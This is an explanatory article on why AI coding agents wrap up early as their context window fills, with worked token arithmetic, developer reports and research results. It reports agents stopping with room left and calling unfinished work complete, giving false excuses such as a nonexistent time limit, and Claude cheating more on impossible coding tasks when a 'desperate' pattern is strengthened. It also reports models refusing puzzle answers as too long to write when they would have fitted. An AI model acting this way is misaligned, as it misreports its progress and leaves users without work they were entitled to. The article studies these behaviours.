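# Why AI agents finish early when their context window fills up

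## What is a context window, and what happens when an agent fills it?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, reading files, running commands and looking at the results until it stops. It can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window, and a long task can fill it. As the space runs out, some agents start to rush, or write a summary and call the job finished when they could still have done more of the work. Developers have nicknamed this "context anxiety". A plainer name is "early wrap-up", which doesn't guess at the cause.

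Language models read and write text in tokens. A token is often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and in English it averages about three quarters of a word. The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes the model's own response in that total, so the question and the answer share the space. A window of 200,000 tokens holds about 150,000 English words, roughly one long novel.

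A separate, smaller limit, called the output limit, caps how much the model can write in a single response. Claude models with a window of one million tokens can write up to 128,000 tokens per response. An agent that tries to write a very large file in one response can therefore be cut off even when its window is 90% empty.

### The loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where an LLM is a large language model. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions, runs the loop, supplies the tools and manages what goes into the context window.

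Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes the cycle in Pi, the company's coding agent. The harness first sends the model standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's message. The model replies with a tool call, such as an instruction to open a file. The harness opens the file, adds both the call and the file's contents to the conversation, and sends the complete conversation back. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, which the harness treats as the end of the turn.

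The basic loop doesn't check whether the task is complete, so an agent can finish early at any step by writing a closing message instead of another tool call.

The harness resends the whole conversation with each request. The model keeps no memory between requests, so anything it needs at step 30 must be in the text it receives at that step. Command output joins the conversation just as a file does and stays there for the rest of the session, according to Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*. The window therefore keeps filling unless the harness or a person intervenes.

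### What takes up the room

Everything in the request counts toward the context window. Anthropic lists the standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the tool definitions, every message so far, the results of tool calls, and any images or documents. The model's reply also counts, as does its reasoning, the text that many current models write to work through a problem before they answer. Anthropic's service removes earlier reasoning from the history on older Claude models but keeps it by default on newer ones, including Opus from version 4.5 and Sonnet from 4.6, so an agent's past reasoning keeps taking up space on those models. Providers charge less for text they have already processed (this is prompt caching), but cached tokens take up as much of the window as any others.

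Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a short session of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in which a user asks it to fix a login bug. About 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything, including 4,200 for the system prompt. The user's request adds 45. The agent then reads four source files (6,900 tokens), gets search results (600), explains the bug (800), edits two files (1,000), and runs the tests, which print 1,200 tokens of output. When it reports success, the session holds a little under 20,000 tokens, more than a third of them from the four source files. The user sees hardly any of this, because the terminal shows a single line for each file.

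Other sessions start with many more tokens already in the window. *Claude Code Context Window*, a July 2026 guide from the software vendor Unblocked, gives a figure of around 42,000 tokens for a session that loads the system prompt, a file of project instructions and the full tool definitions from one external server. That fills about a fifth of a 200,000-token window before any work begins.

Suppose an agent has a longer job, migrating 40 files from an old software library to a new one, with a context window of 200,000 tokens. It starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions, which is between the two opening loads above. Each step (a tool call, its result and the model's reasoning about it) adds 3,000 tokens. That is more than any of the four file reads in the simulated session, the largest of which used 2,400, but it is a reasonable round number for an agent that reasons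 at every step and sometimes gets back a long error log. The agent takes three steps per file, one to read it, one to edit it and one to run its tests.

After *n* steps the window holds 20,000 + 3,000 × *n* tokens. It passes 160,000 tokens, 80% of 200,000, during step 47 and reaches 200,000 at the end of step 60.

| Steps taken | Tokens in the window | Share of the window | Files finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
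| 0 | 20,000 | 10% | 0 |
| 30 | 110,000 | 55% | 10 |
| 47 | 161,000 | 80.5% | 15 |
| 60 | 200,000 | 100% | 20 |

The whole migration needs 120 steps and 380,000 tokens, nearly twice what the window holds, so the agent cannot finish in one uninterrupted pass. At step 47, it has finished 15 files and has 39,000 tokens left. That is enough for 13 more steps, which would bring it to 20 files, half the total. If it stops at step 47 and reports the migration complete, it leaves unfinished five files that it had room for and another 20 that it could have reached if the harness had made space.

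### At the limit

What happens at step 61 depends on the harness and on the service that runs the model. The service can reject the request, and then the harness gets an error and the model produces nothing. A chat application can drop the oldest text to make room for the newest. The harness can compact the session, which means replacing its earlier parts with a summary and continuing the same session. The harness or the user can also clear the window and start a new session, with or without written notes from the old one.

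A request may also fit in the window but leave too little space for a full-length reply. From Claude 4.5 onward, Anthropic's service accepts such a request. If the model then runs out of window while writing, the reply stops and the harness receives a code giving the reason. With earlier models, the service returns an error immediately.

Coding agents mostly try to act before any of this happens. Pi compacts the conversation when it nears the window's size, and does so in the middle of a turn if an overflow error still occurs. Earendil points out that a user who starts a new conversation instead loses the earlier decisions and unresolved work unless someone has written them down.

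Heavy users often reach the compaction threshold. *Claude Code Auto Compact Across 15 Agents* (Raja, 2026) reports a week of compactions in a private fleet of coding agents set to compact at 200,000 tokens. Short-lived worker agents, which do one job and exit, had a median of one compaction per session. Agents that managed a single project had a median of two. The coordinating agents, which run all day, had a median of 14, and a tenth of their sessions had about 148 or more. This is one developer's unusually busy set-up. Still, agents like those coordinators routinely work with a nearly full window, so anything a model tends to do in that condition will happen many times a day.

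### Context rot

Besides running out of space in a long session, models get less accurate as their context grows, an effect developers call context rot. Anthropic gives two causes. The first is that language models use a design called the transformer, which relates every token to every other token, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs. The migrating agent begins with 400 million pairs and ends with 40 billion, and the model becomes less able to track them. The second is that models learn from text in which short passages are more common than long ones, so they have less practice with connections that span a very long context. Anthropic describes the decline as gradual and says it occurs in all models but is milder in some.

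The scores that vendors quote for Claude come from MRCR, a test that hides several similar items in a long text and asks the model for a particular one. The vendor Unblocked reports that with a million tokens of text, Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%, in what was then Anthropic's most recent published comparison. *Claude Code*, a 2026 guide from another vendor, Verdent, gives a score of 78.3% for Opus 4.6 on the version with eight hidden items. Both vendors are repeating Anthropic's numbers, and both models have since had successors. A score at a single length also can't show where the decline begins. Verdent cites developers' reports from real coding sessions, which put the first measurable trouble at around 400,000 tokens and unreliable retrieval past 600,000 on Sonnet 4.6. Those reports are informal, and newer models may do better. The test scores are stronger evidence that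 a model can accept a million tokens and still use them poorly, and they differ fourfold between two models from the same company.

So an agent late in a long session has reason to be careful. By step 47, the migrating agent may have lost a naming rule it worked out while editing the third file. It could sensibly reread that file, rerun the whole test suite, or hand over to a fresh session. But that risk doesn't justify reporting 25 untouched or half-edited files as done.

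Context rot also makes early wrap-up harder to study. One agent might skip the last files in a migration because it has lost track of them, and another because its window looks nearly full. Both leave the same half-migrated folder, so an observer who sees only the folder can't tell why the agent skipped the files.

### Window sizes and compaction points in late 2026

The standard context window for Anthropic's current models is one million tokens. Anthropic lists this size for the Fable and Mythos families, Opus and Sonnet from version 4.6, and Haiku 5.5. Its other models, including Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, have 200,000-token windows. The 40-file migration, at 380,000 tokens, would take up 38% of the larger window.

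An agent can't necessarily use the whole window, though. Claude Code compacts automatically at a set threshold, which Anthropic has both raised and lowered during 2026. In July, according to Unblocked, models with a million-token window compacted at roughly 967,000 tokens. *Claude Code v2.1.247 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) reported that Anthropic raised Sonnet 5 to the full million as well at the end of August. Version 2.1.334, released on 1 December, then lowered the default threshold to about 400,000 on many of these models. *Claude Code v2.1.334* (oaoage, 2026), an AI-written Japanese news note on the official release, says the change is reaching users in stages.

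According to Claude Code's documentation, quoted by Raja, compaction on the 400,000 setting actually runs at about 367,000 tokens. The July and December thresholds both leave about 33,000 tokens free, presumably to make room for writing the summary. If the same margin applied in a 200,000-token window, the migrating agent would reach compaction at 167,000 tokens, after 49 steps, two more than it took to pass the 80% mark.

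Users can choose another figure. *Autocompact at 400k Feels About Right* (Spletzer, 2026) describes a Claude Code update that offered 400,000 tokens as the default. Spletzer recommends normally staying within that limit and leaving the rest of the million-token window for an occasional giant log file. Raja keeps the coordinating agents at 200,000 and gives the others 400,000.

A harness may summarise a conversation while 600,000 tokens are still free. Claude Code's documentation, as Raja quotes it, gives cost as the reason, since later requests are smaller when compaction comes sooner. In the migration, the harness resends the history at every step, so the first 60 steps send the model about 6.5 million tokens in total, although the window never holds more than 200,000 at once. Running all 120 steps in one large window without compaction would send about 23.8 million, more than three and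 a half times as many tokens for twice as many steps. Caching lowers the cost of most of those tokens but doesn't eliminate it, as Raja counts a cached token at a tenth of the price of a fresh one.

Spletzer also takes the lower default as a sign that Anthropic expects worse results from very long contexts. That is a guess, though the new default matches the point where Verdent's developers began to notice trouble. Either way, the size of a model's window no longer determines when an agent will reach a limit. Under the new default, the 40-file migration would reach compaction after 116 steps, with 38 files finished and more than 600,000 tokens of the window still empty.

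## What have developers seen agents do near the limit?

The phrase "context anxiety" spread from a blog post by Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. Cognition tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for several days before Anthropic released the model on 29 September 2025. *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) reported that the model worked so differently from earlier ones that Cognition had to rethink Devin's architecture. A longer post, "Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5: Lessons and Challenges", described the difficulties, and Nolan (2025) covered it for Fortune a week later in *‘I think you’re testing me’*.

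As Sonnet 4.5 approached its context limit, it began to summarise its work unprompted and make quicker decisions so that it could finish. Cognition's researchers also saw it cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it had plenty of room left, apparently because it underestimated how many tokens remained.

Some of the behaviour developers saw was useful. Sonnet 4.5 wrote notes and summaries for itself, more noticeably near the end of its window, and often checked its own results. In the 40-file migration, a summary written at step 45 is useful if the harness is about to compact the session, but harmful if the agent then stops. Cognition concluded, in the post that Nolan quotes, that its engineers now had to plan for when the model would summarise on its own, as well as when Devin should step in.

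Cognition was well placed to notice all this because it runs Devin's harness and had used earlier Claude models in the same product. But neither Marcu's announcement nor Nolan's article reports how many sessions ended early or how full the window was when they did. Marcu quotes Cognition's Scott Wu, who credits the model with an 18% gain in planning performance and a 12% gain in end-to-end test scores. The longer post's blurb, which a Bluesky thread called *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (2025) reproduced that day, attributes a 12% gain to the rebuilt Devin. An outsider can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the rebuild, or how much ending early had hurt performance.

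Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* quotes Wu among its customer praise, so Cognition was promoting the model on the day it complained about it. If anything, that makes the complaint more believable, although Cognition also had a commercial interest in telling a story about hard engineering problems, because it advertised the rebuilt Devin.

### One name for three behaviours

Two research groups took up the term in 2026, and each applied it to something other than what Cognition had seen.

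*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) cites Cognition's post, but it studies models answering a single puzzle, with no long session beforehand. It defines context anxiety as a model's worry that a task will exceed its token limit even though it has enough tokens. The model may then give up on the answer as too long to write, even with its context window almost empty.

In the migration, this would happen if a user pasted in all 40 files and asked for the new versions in one reply. The model might rewrite three and reply that the rest would exceed its capacity. The user could check that by counting tokens. The four files in Anthropic's login-bug session averaged about 1,700 tokens each. Forty files that size would total about 69,000 tokens, well under the 128,000 that Claude models with a million-token window can write in one response.

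Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA, in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, gave models a tool for compacting their own history whenever they chose. They use "context anxiety" in a third sense, to mean compacting while plenty of space remains. One model, Kimi K3, typically first compacted with only 29% of a 128,000-token budget in use, unless its instructions told it to wait. If the migrating agent compacted at about that share of a 200,000-token window, it would do so after 13 steps, with four files done. It would then continue, and might well finish all 40.

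Devoto and colleagues say they are following Igbinedion's group, who studied models that misjudge their remaining tokens. But a model can compact early without misjudging anything, since cost and context rot both favour a short history. In the NVIDIA study, the behaviour closest to Cognition's account came from Claude Opus 5.5, which mostly answered instead of continuing after a warning that its context was nearly full. The paper reports this in a separate section and doesn't call it context anxiety.

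A finding about "context anxiety" may be about an agent that stops early, a model that declines to write a long answer, or an agent that tidies its history too soon. "Early wrap-up" refers only to the behaviour Cognition described.

### Reports from other products

The closest match to Cognition's account concerns a different company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5. In *GPT5 bug after several requests stops working properly*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user complains that GPT-5 handled ten documents at a time, then three, then none. The user had to start a new chat by the time the context was 40–50% full. When asked to run a test ten times, GPT-5 ran it once and waited for the user to tell it to continue, while Claude and Grok models ran it all ten times.

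This rough comparison between models, which most complaints lack, suggests that the cause was specific to GPT-5. Cursor's software might still be the cause, since it may send each model different hidden instructions. Context rot could also cause a gradual decline that goes away in a new chat.

Agents sometimes stop early and give a reason that has nothing to do with context. In *How to get Codex-5.1-Max to finish long tasks?*, a user on OpenAI's forum describes asking a coding model to fix every problem that two code-checking tools had found. The model stopped with more than 20 left and wrote, "I wasn't able to finish this in the time we have." There was no time limit. After the user told it so and coaxed it further, it worked for a long time and finished the job. This is a reason to be cautious when an agent says it is running out of context, since that explanation may also be false.

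One developer did publish counts. benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, used Claude to analyse 6,852 of the developer's own Claude Code session files from January to April 2026. The set-up included a script that ran whenever an agent tried to stop and searched its message for about 30 suspicious phrases. The script fired 173 times in 17 days. The categories that benvanik lists add up to only 149:

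| What the agent's message did | Times |
| --- | --- |
| Disowned a problem ("existing issue") | 73 |
| Asked permission to continue | 40 |
| Declared a "good stopping point" or similar | 18 |
| Labelled a defect a known limitation or future work | 14 |
| Cited the length of the session | 4 |

Session length accounts for under 3% of the listed cases. On this evidence, an agent that quits early usually gives some other excuse, or none. However, the script could only catch phrases, so it would have missed an agent that wrapped up with its window 90% full and reported success. The counts also don't record how full the window was. The report cites a count of zero before 8 March as proof that the agents had got worse. But benvanik added each phrase after a specific incident, so the zero may only mean that the script wasn't running yet.

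According to the report, the cause was a reduction in the reasoning that Claude does before it acts. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, replying as bcherny on the programmers' forum Hacker News, said that the setting benvanik had pointed to only hides the reasoning from the user's screen and doesn't change the amount. But Anthropic later traced user complaints from that spring to changes in its own product, including a bug that dropped Claude's earlier reasoning from stale sessions. Its engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause even though they could inspect the code, so a customer could hardly have found it from session logs.

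More recent models can work for much longer before they stop. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research, says that before Claude Fable 5 an agent could stay on task for a few minutes, perhaps an hour. Earlier models investigating a system failure would name the first plausible cause and stop. Alberti once told Fable 5 at bedtime to keep going until morning, and found that it had worked for eight hours and made real progress.

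An agent that works all night has probably passed its compaction threshold several times, so Alberti's account is some evidence that agents don't generally quit near the limit. The evidence is weak because he describes one striking night on a page that advertises the model, he had told the agent not to stop, and he doesn't mention tokens or windows. The older models' habit of stopping at the first plausible cause sounds more like shallow investigation than wrapping up early.

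### Telling early wrap-up from its look-alikes

Most of these observers saw an agent stop and then had to guess why. Here is how five different stories could look in the log of the 40-file migration, with the 200,000-token window and the three steps per file from before:

| What happened | Latest entry in the log | Window in use | Files finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early wrap-up | A message reporting the migration complete | 161,000 tokens (80.5%) | 15 |
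| Ran out of room | An error, with no closing message from the model | 200,000 tokens (100%) | 20 |
| Lost the thread | Another edit to a file it had already migrated | Drops at compaction, then refills | Stuck at 16 |
| Wrongly believed it had finished | A message reporting the migration complete | 128,000 tokens (64%) | 12 |
| Honest stop | A message naming the 24 files that remain | 164,000 tokens (82%) | 16 |

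Running out of room is the easiest to recognise, because the software reports it. A user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, posted an example under the title *Codex reports "Codex ran out of room in the model's context window"*. The app used to compact full sessions automatically, but then for several days it showed an error instead. In a case like that, the session stops because the harness failed to make space, not because the model decided to stop.

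An agent that has lost track of its task often keeps going for too long. *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop* describes how Codex spent the night redoing finished work and used up a week's allowance without completing the task. The user suspected that repeated compactions were the cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, OpenAI's inquiry into complaints about Codex, lends that some support. It found that a growing share of sessions were using compaction and that performance in OpenAI's tests worsened as compactions accumulated.

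A false fact in the context can have a similar effect. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, calls this context poisoning. While playing an old Pokémon game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours looking for tea to give a guard, an item that exists only in a later remake.

Early wrap-up is harder to distinguish from a mistaken belief that the work is done, because both end in the same cheerful message. The mistaken agent in the table first searched the folder for uses of the old library, found only 12 of the 40 files, migrated those and stopped. A careful reader could find the short list near the top of the log, but the reason is often harder to see.

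In *Tell HN*, a Hacker News post from April 2026, a user describes Claude 4.7 stopping without running the tests that a script required. When the user complained, Claude wrote that it had treated its response as complete and had been prioritising "wrapping up". Claude didn't mention context, although this sounds like early wrap-up. The explanation is also weak evidence of what caused the stop, because Claude gave it afterwards, in response to the complaint.

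An agent can report its progress accurately and still stop early. The agent that names the 24 remaining files still had room for 12 more steps, enough to finish four of them. The early stop does little harm if the harness starts a fresh session from that list, but otherwise, if the user has gone to bed, the remaining files have to wait until morning.

The log of one run often doesn't show why an agent stopped, but a second run in which the window appears larger can help. An agent that stopped because its window seemed nearly full should get further, even if the harness still enforces the old limit, while one that had finished a list of 12 files will stop there again. Cognition came close to running this test when it switched on Sonnet 4.5's million-token window but let Devin use only 200,000 tokens of it, and according to Nolan, the shortcuts disappeared.

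## How does an agent know how much room it has left?

A language model has no built-in measure of how full its context window is. It receives a string of tokens and produces the next one, and the string doesn't normally include its own length. The harness has the exact figure because the service that runs the model reports each request's token count along with the reply. Unless the service or the harness writes that figure into the text, the model has to guess.

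In one blogger's experiment, a model adjusted little to a limit it hadn't been told about. *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* describes 250 requests sent to Claude Sonnet 4.5, covering five small tasks in coding, planning and research. Some requests capped the reply at 250 tokens without telling the model. Claude still wrote at its usual length, and the service cut off 82% of those replies partway through. This was an output limit rather than a context window, but a model can't detect either one on its own.

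### Notices from the service

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 with a feature it calls context awareness, which tells the model in plain text how much room it has left. Anthropic's service states the total size of the window, 200,000 tokens, in the system prompt of every request. After each tool call, it adds a running count in the form "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining". Developers don't have to turn this on or write the notices themselves.

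In the 40-file migration, the agent would see a notice after its first step showing 23,000 tokens used and 177,000 remaining. After step 47, the notice would show 161,000 used and 39,000 remaining. These numbers are accurate, but the agent still has to work out whether the unfinished files will fit in the remaining space.

In October 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* compared a model without these notices to a contestant in a cooking show without a clock. Anthropic said it had trained Claude to use the figures to keep working until the end of a task. Cognition had just reported nearly the opposite effect. Both effects could occur together, since a model that can see how much room it has left may use all of it and still rush near the end.

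Anthropic has since changed which models get the notices. The October 2025 documentation listed Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. By June 2026 Anthropic had added Sonnet 4.6, whose notices counted down from one million tokens. According to the current documentation, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 get the notices. The documentation no longer includes the cooking-show comparison or the claim about training, and it gives no reason for the change. Anthropic also plans to retire Sonnet 4.5.

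Anthropic's most capable models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, now run without an automatic count of their remaining context. If one of them finishes early, an automatic count can't be the cause, although the harness may be supplying its own figures.

### Counters that developers add

Developers can still give most newer Claude models a countdown. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that lets a developer set a budget of at least 20,000 tokens for a whole task, and the service gives the model a running count of the tokens left.

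The countdown tracks how much of the task's token budget is left, which can differ a lot from the room left in the window. The harness resends the whole conversation with every request, but the budget counts each piece of text only once. In Anthropic's example, an agent has a budget of 100,000 tokens to audit code for security problems. It uses 5,000 tokens on reasoning and a tool call, reads a 2,800-token result, and uses 4,000 more on its next call. It then reads 1,200 tokens of search output and writes a 6,000-token report. That adds up to 19,000 tokens and leaves 81,000.

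A task budget is advisory, so the service doesn't stop the model when the count reaches zero. Anthropic's stated aim is for Claude to "finish gracefully" as the budget runs down, for example by summarising its findings and reporting its progress. This is useful when the budget reflects a real limit, but a countdown that runs too fast will make Claude wrap up early.

Anthropic warned developers in June 2026 against double-counting the history that a harness resends. Its service already counts those tokens, so if the developer also subtracts them from the remaining budget, the count falls too quickly and Claude wraps up before it needs to.

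Suppose the developer running the migration sets a budget of 400,000 tokens. The 120 steps use 360,000, so the job fits. If the developer makes this mistake, though, the countdown subtracts every token twice. After 47 steps the agent has spent 141,000 tokens and has 259,000 left, but the countdown shows 118,000. It reaches zero during step 67, with 22 files finished. Anthropic gives no measurements with its warning, but as Claude's developer it says directly that a wrong number can make the model stop early.

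An experimental mode in OpenAI's Codex, off by default, gives the model its remaining context capacity with each call, according to *Codex CLI v0.153.0* (2026). The model can then adjust its pace or compact its context early.

Researchers often build counters into their own harnesses too, and these vary in what they count and how often they report. Devoto and colleagues used a live indicator of context use and a warning near the limit. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), Claude Code and Codex receive a count of model calls used and remaining after each tenth of their allowance. The agents in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) get an update after every step, including how much of the budget the previous step used. Only the tokens they write count against the budget, so reading a long file doesn't reduce it. An agent with that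 kind of counter could have plenty of budget left and a nearly full window.

A harness can also leave the model to calculate how much it has left. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) describes a test with a $10,000 budget for web searches. One version of the prompt gives the number of searches remaining, and the other gives only the price of a search and the number made so far. At $50 a search, after 120 searches, the first version would give the number remaining as 80, and the model would have to work that out from the second. Claude's context window notices give the amount remaining, as the first version does.

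### The model's own guess

Even an agent that knows exactly how many tokens it has left must estimate how many the rest of the job will take. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models make this estimate. The researchers first let each agent work through a task without enforcing a budget and recorded how many tokens it used. Then they replayed the recording up to each step, told the model how many tokens it had used so far, and asked for a range that would cover the number it still needed. The model could also answer that the task was impossible. Because the recording continued to the end, the researchers could check each answer against what happened in the rest of the run.

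One study tested five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, a search task, a set of real software bugs and a simulated warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated the cost more often than they overestimated it. On the software bugs, even the best model, GPT-5.2 Instant, gave a range that contained the true cost only 44% of the time. Qwen3 235B's range contained it 6.5% of the time. The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

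This kind of mistake should keep an agent working too long. If the migrating agent expects each file to take 6,000 tokens instead of 9,000, it will calculate that its last 39,000 tokens are enough for six more files, when they are enough for only four. It might then run out of room partway through the fifth. An agent that stops too early must have overestimated the remaining work, underestimated the remaining room, or stopped for a reason unrelated to the arithmetic.

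Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. Nolan quotes Cognition's engineers as saying that the model was "very precise about these wrong estimates". For instance, such a model might state at step 47 that it has 14,200 tokens left when it has 39,000, and conclude that it can finish only one more file. An exact figure looks like a reading from a counter, so a person checking the log would have little reason to doubt it.

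Sonnet 4.5's mistake is strange because Anthropic's service was supposed to send it the correct number after every tool call. The model gets no notices while it is reasoning or writing, so it may have lost count between them. It may also have set tokens aside for a final summary and reported only the remainder. Both explanations are guesses, and Nolan's account doesn't give an example of the error or say how large it was.

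### A bigger window on paper

Cognition gave Devin the one-million-token window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens. This didn't correct the bad estimates of remaining room, but it made them harmless. The October 2025 documentation suggests how this could have worked. For customers testing the larger window, the opening notice gave the total as one million tokens, so later notices presumably counted down from there.

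| Tokens used | Left in a 200,000-token window | Left in a one-million-token window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 180,000 (90%) | 980,000 (98%) |
| 100,000 | 100,000 (50%) | 900,000 (90%) |
| 160,000 | 40,000 (20%) | 840,000 (84%) |
| 200,000 | 0 (0%) | 800,000 (80%) |

Under Cognition's cap, the model would never have read that it had less than 80% of its window left. A bad estimate would hardly have mattered either, because a model that had used 160,000 tokens and guessed that it had half as much room left as it really did would still have expected to have 420,000 more.

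The usable room was the same with either window, and context rot should have been the same too. If the shortcuts disappeared anyway, the model's estimate of its remaining room probably mattered more than the actual amount.

That is a reasonable reading of the episode, but Cognition didn't publish a controlled comparison. It was also rebuilding Devin for the new model at the time, so another change could have helped. Turning on the larger window may have changed how Anthropic ran the model as well as the number in the notices.

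The trick also means the harness has to make sure the model's notes get written, because a model that expects to have 800,000 tokens left has no reason to write them just before the harness cuts it off at 200,000. The trick no longer works in the same form, because Sonnet 4.5 now has only the 200,000-token window and Anthropic's million-token models don't get the notices.

Anthropic has found some evidence that a shrinking token budget affects a model's internal activity. For *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, its researchers had Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion, and then looked for those patterns in other situations. Late in one coding session, the pattern for "desperate" became active as Claude noted how much of its token budget it had used. The Transmitter,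 a neuroscience news site, quotes from Claude's reasoning in that case: "I need to be efficient."

When the researchers artificially strengthened the "desperate" pattern, Claude cheated more often on coding tasks with impossible requirements. A low token count could plausibly lead to shortcuts in the same way, but the token case is a single example, and the cheating tests didn't involve a shrinking budget. Anthropic also says these findings don't show whether the model feels anything.

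### Experiments with visible budgets

The most direct test of a counter used tool calls instead of tokens. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and opening pages, with a set limit on the number of calls to each tool. In half the runs, a counter told the agent after every tool result how many calls it had used and how many remained.

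The table shows the averages per question for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions that take persistent searching to answer.

| Counter | Calls allowed per tool | Searches made | Pages opened | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | 10 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 10.3% |
| No | 30 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 10.5% |
| No | 100 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 12.6% |
| Yes | 10 | 8.5 | 1.1 | 12.8% |

Without the counter, agents with 100 searches available stopped after about 14. Liu and colleagues say these agents quit because they thought they had a good enough answer or were stuck, even though the context window still had space. With ten calls of each kind allowed, agents that could see the counter searched slightly more and opened nearly twice as many pages as those that couldn't. They got about as many answers right as agents with ten times the allowance and no counter, and they cost 31% less to run.

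The counter also raised accuracy when every agent had 100 calls per tool, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points across all three models and all three sets of questions. Some of those gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but an improvement in all nine comparisons is unlikely to be luck.

In this experiment, an accurate counter made agents keep going longer and use their budget better. However, the agents also got a guide to using their budget at different levels, and each update included an instruction to make the best use of what they had, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the encouragement. The counter also usually showed agents that they had plenty left, for example when they had made 14 of their 100 searches. An agent in a nearly full context window would instead see that it was about to run out.

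A counter can also make an agent stop sooner, which is sometimes what researchers want. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) limited a coding agent to 120 commands. Without a running count, agents couldn't tell they were running out and tended to use up their commands exploring the code and submit nothing, so the researchers added one. This is the opposite failure from finishing early, though the paper mentions it only when describing its set-up and gives no figures.

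The blogger who tested Sonnet 4.5 also told Claude, in 50 runs, that it had about 500 tokens left for its reply when it really had plenty. Claude still finished the work, and every answer passed, as in the runs without any limit. On the planning task, it wrote about 35% less planning relative to the amount of code. The scoring only checked whether the answers contained certain expected features, so it could have missed a drop in quality.

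Economising is enough for small tasks like those, which fit in one reply, but shorter plans won't finish the migration with 25 files left and room for about five. In the same June 2026 documentation, Anthropic wrote that when the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, Claude may refuse to start, cut the task down drastically, or stop early with part of the work done. For the migration, 20,000 tokens would cover two files.

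## Do models give up on tasks they have room to finish?

It is hard to prove that an agent stopped with room to finish, because nobody knows beforehand how many tokens a real job will take. Igbinedion and colleagues at MIT therefore used a puzzle whose solution has a known length. They gave each model one puzzle at a time to see whether it would abandon an answer as too long to write when it would have fitted.

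The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the smaller *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, then moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and twelve take 4,095. The method is the same at every size, so the larger puzzles mostly test whether a model can write a long answer without a mistake.

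### 270 puzzles and six models

The test set had 270 puzzles, 30 at each of nine sizes between 2 and 12 disks. Igbinedion and colleagues used five sets of names for the pegs. Three pegs allow six choices of start and finish, and six times five is 30, so the 30 puzzles of each size are probably one puzzle under different names. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which have since had successors. Of the 1,620 attempts, 1,585 produced usable data.

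The prompt instructed the model to give its reasoning and then list every move, one per line, and mentioned no length limit. Another language model, the judge, then read the reasoning and counted length complaints, which are statements that the full answer would be too long to write out, such as "I cannot print all the moves". The judge was instructed to ignore remarks that the puzzle was merely difficult.

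Igbinedion and colleagues call a failure "anxiety-driven" if the model gave up on the puzzle, complaining about length, and "capability-driven" if it tried and got the moves wrong. The failure counts in the last column are estimates based on the paper's accuracy figures.

| Model | Anxiety-driven | Capability-driven | Failures out of 270 (approx.) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 26.6% | 86 |
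| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% | 98 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% | 93 |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 80.3% | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% | 106 |

Complaints became more common as the puzzles grew, and Sonnet 3.7 and R1 refused nearly all of the largest ones. But Sonnet 4.5, whose rushing in long sessions led Cognition to write about context anxiety, complained about length in only about 8 of its 75 failures on these single-question tests. One possible reason is that Anthropic's service gives the model a notice of its window size, which may have signaled to Sonnet 4.5 that it had plenty of space.

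### How good is the judge?

Igbinedion and colleagues checked their detector by having three people label 50 of the reasoning texts. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 among the three people and 0.42 between their consensus and a panel of six judge models, both moderate at best. If people with the same instructions often disagree about whether a text contains a length complaint, the category is blurry.

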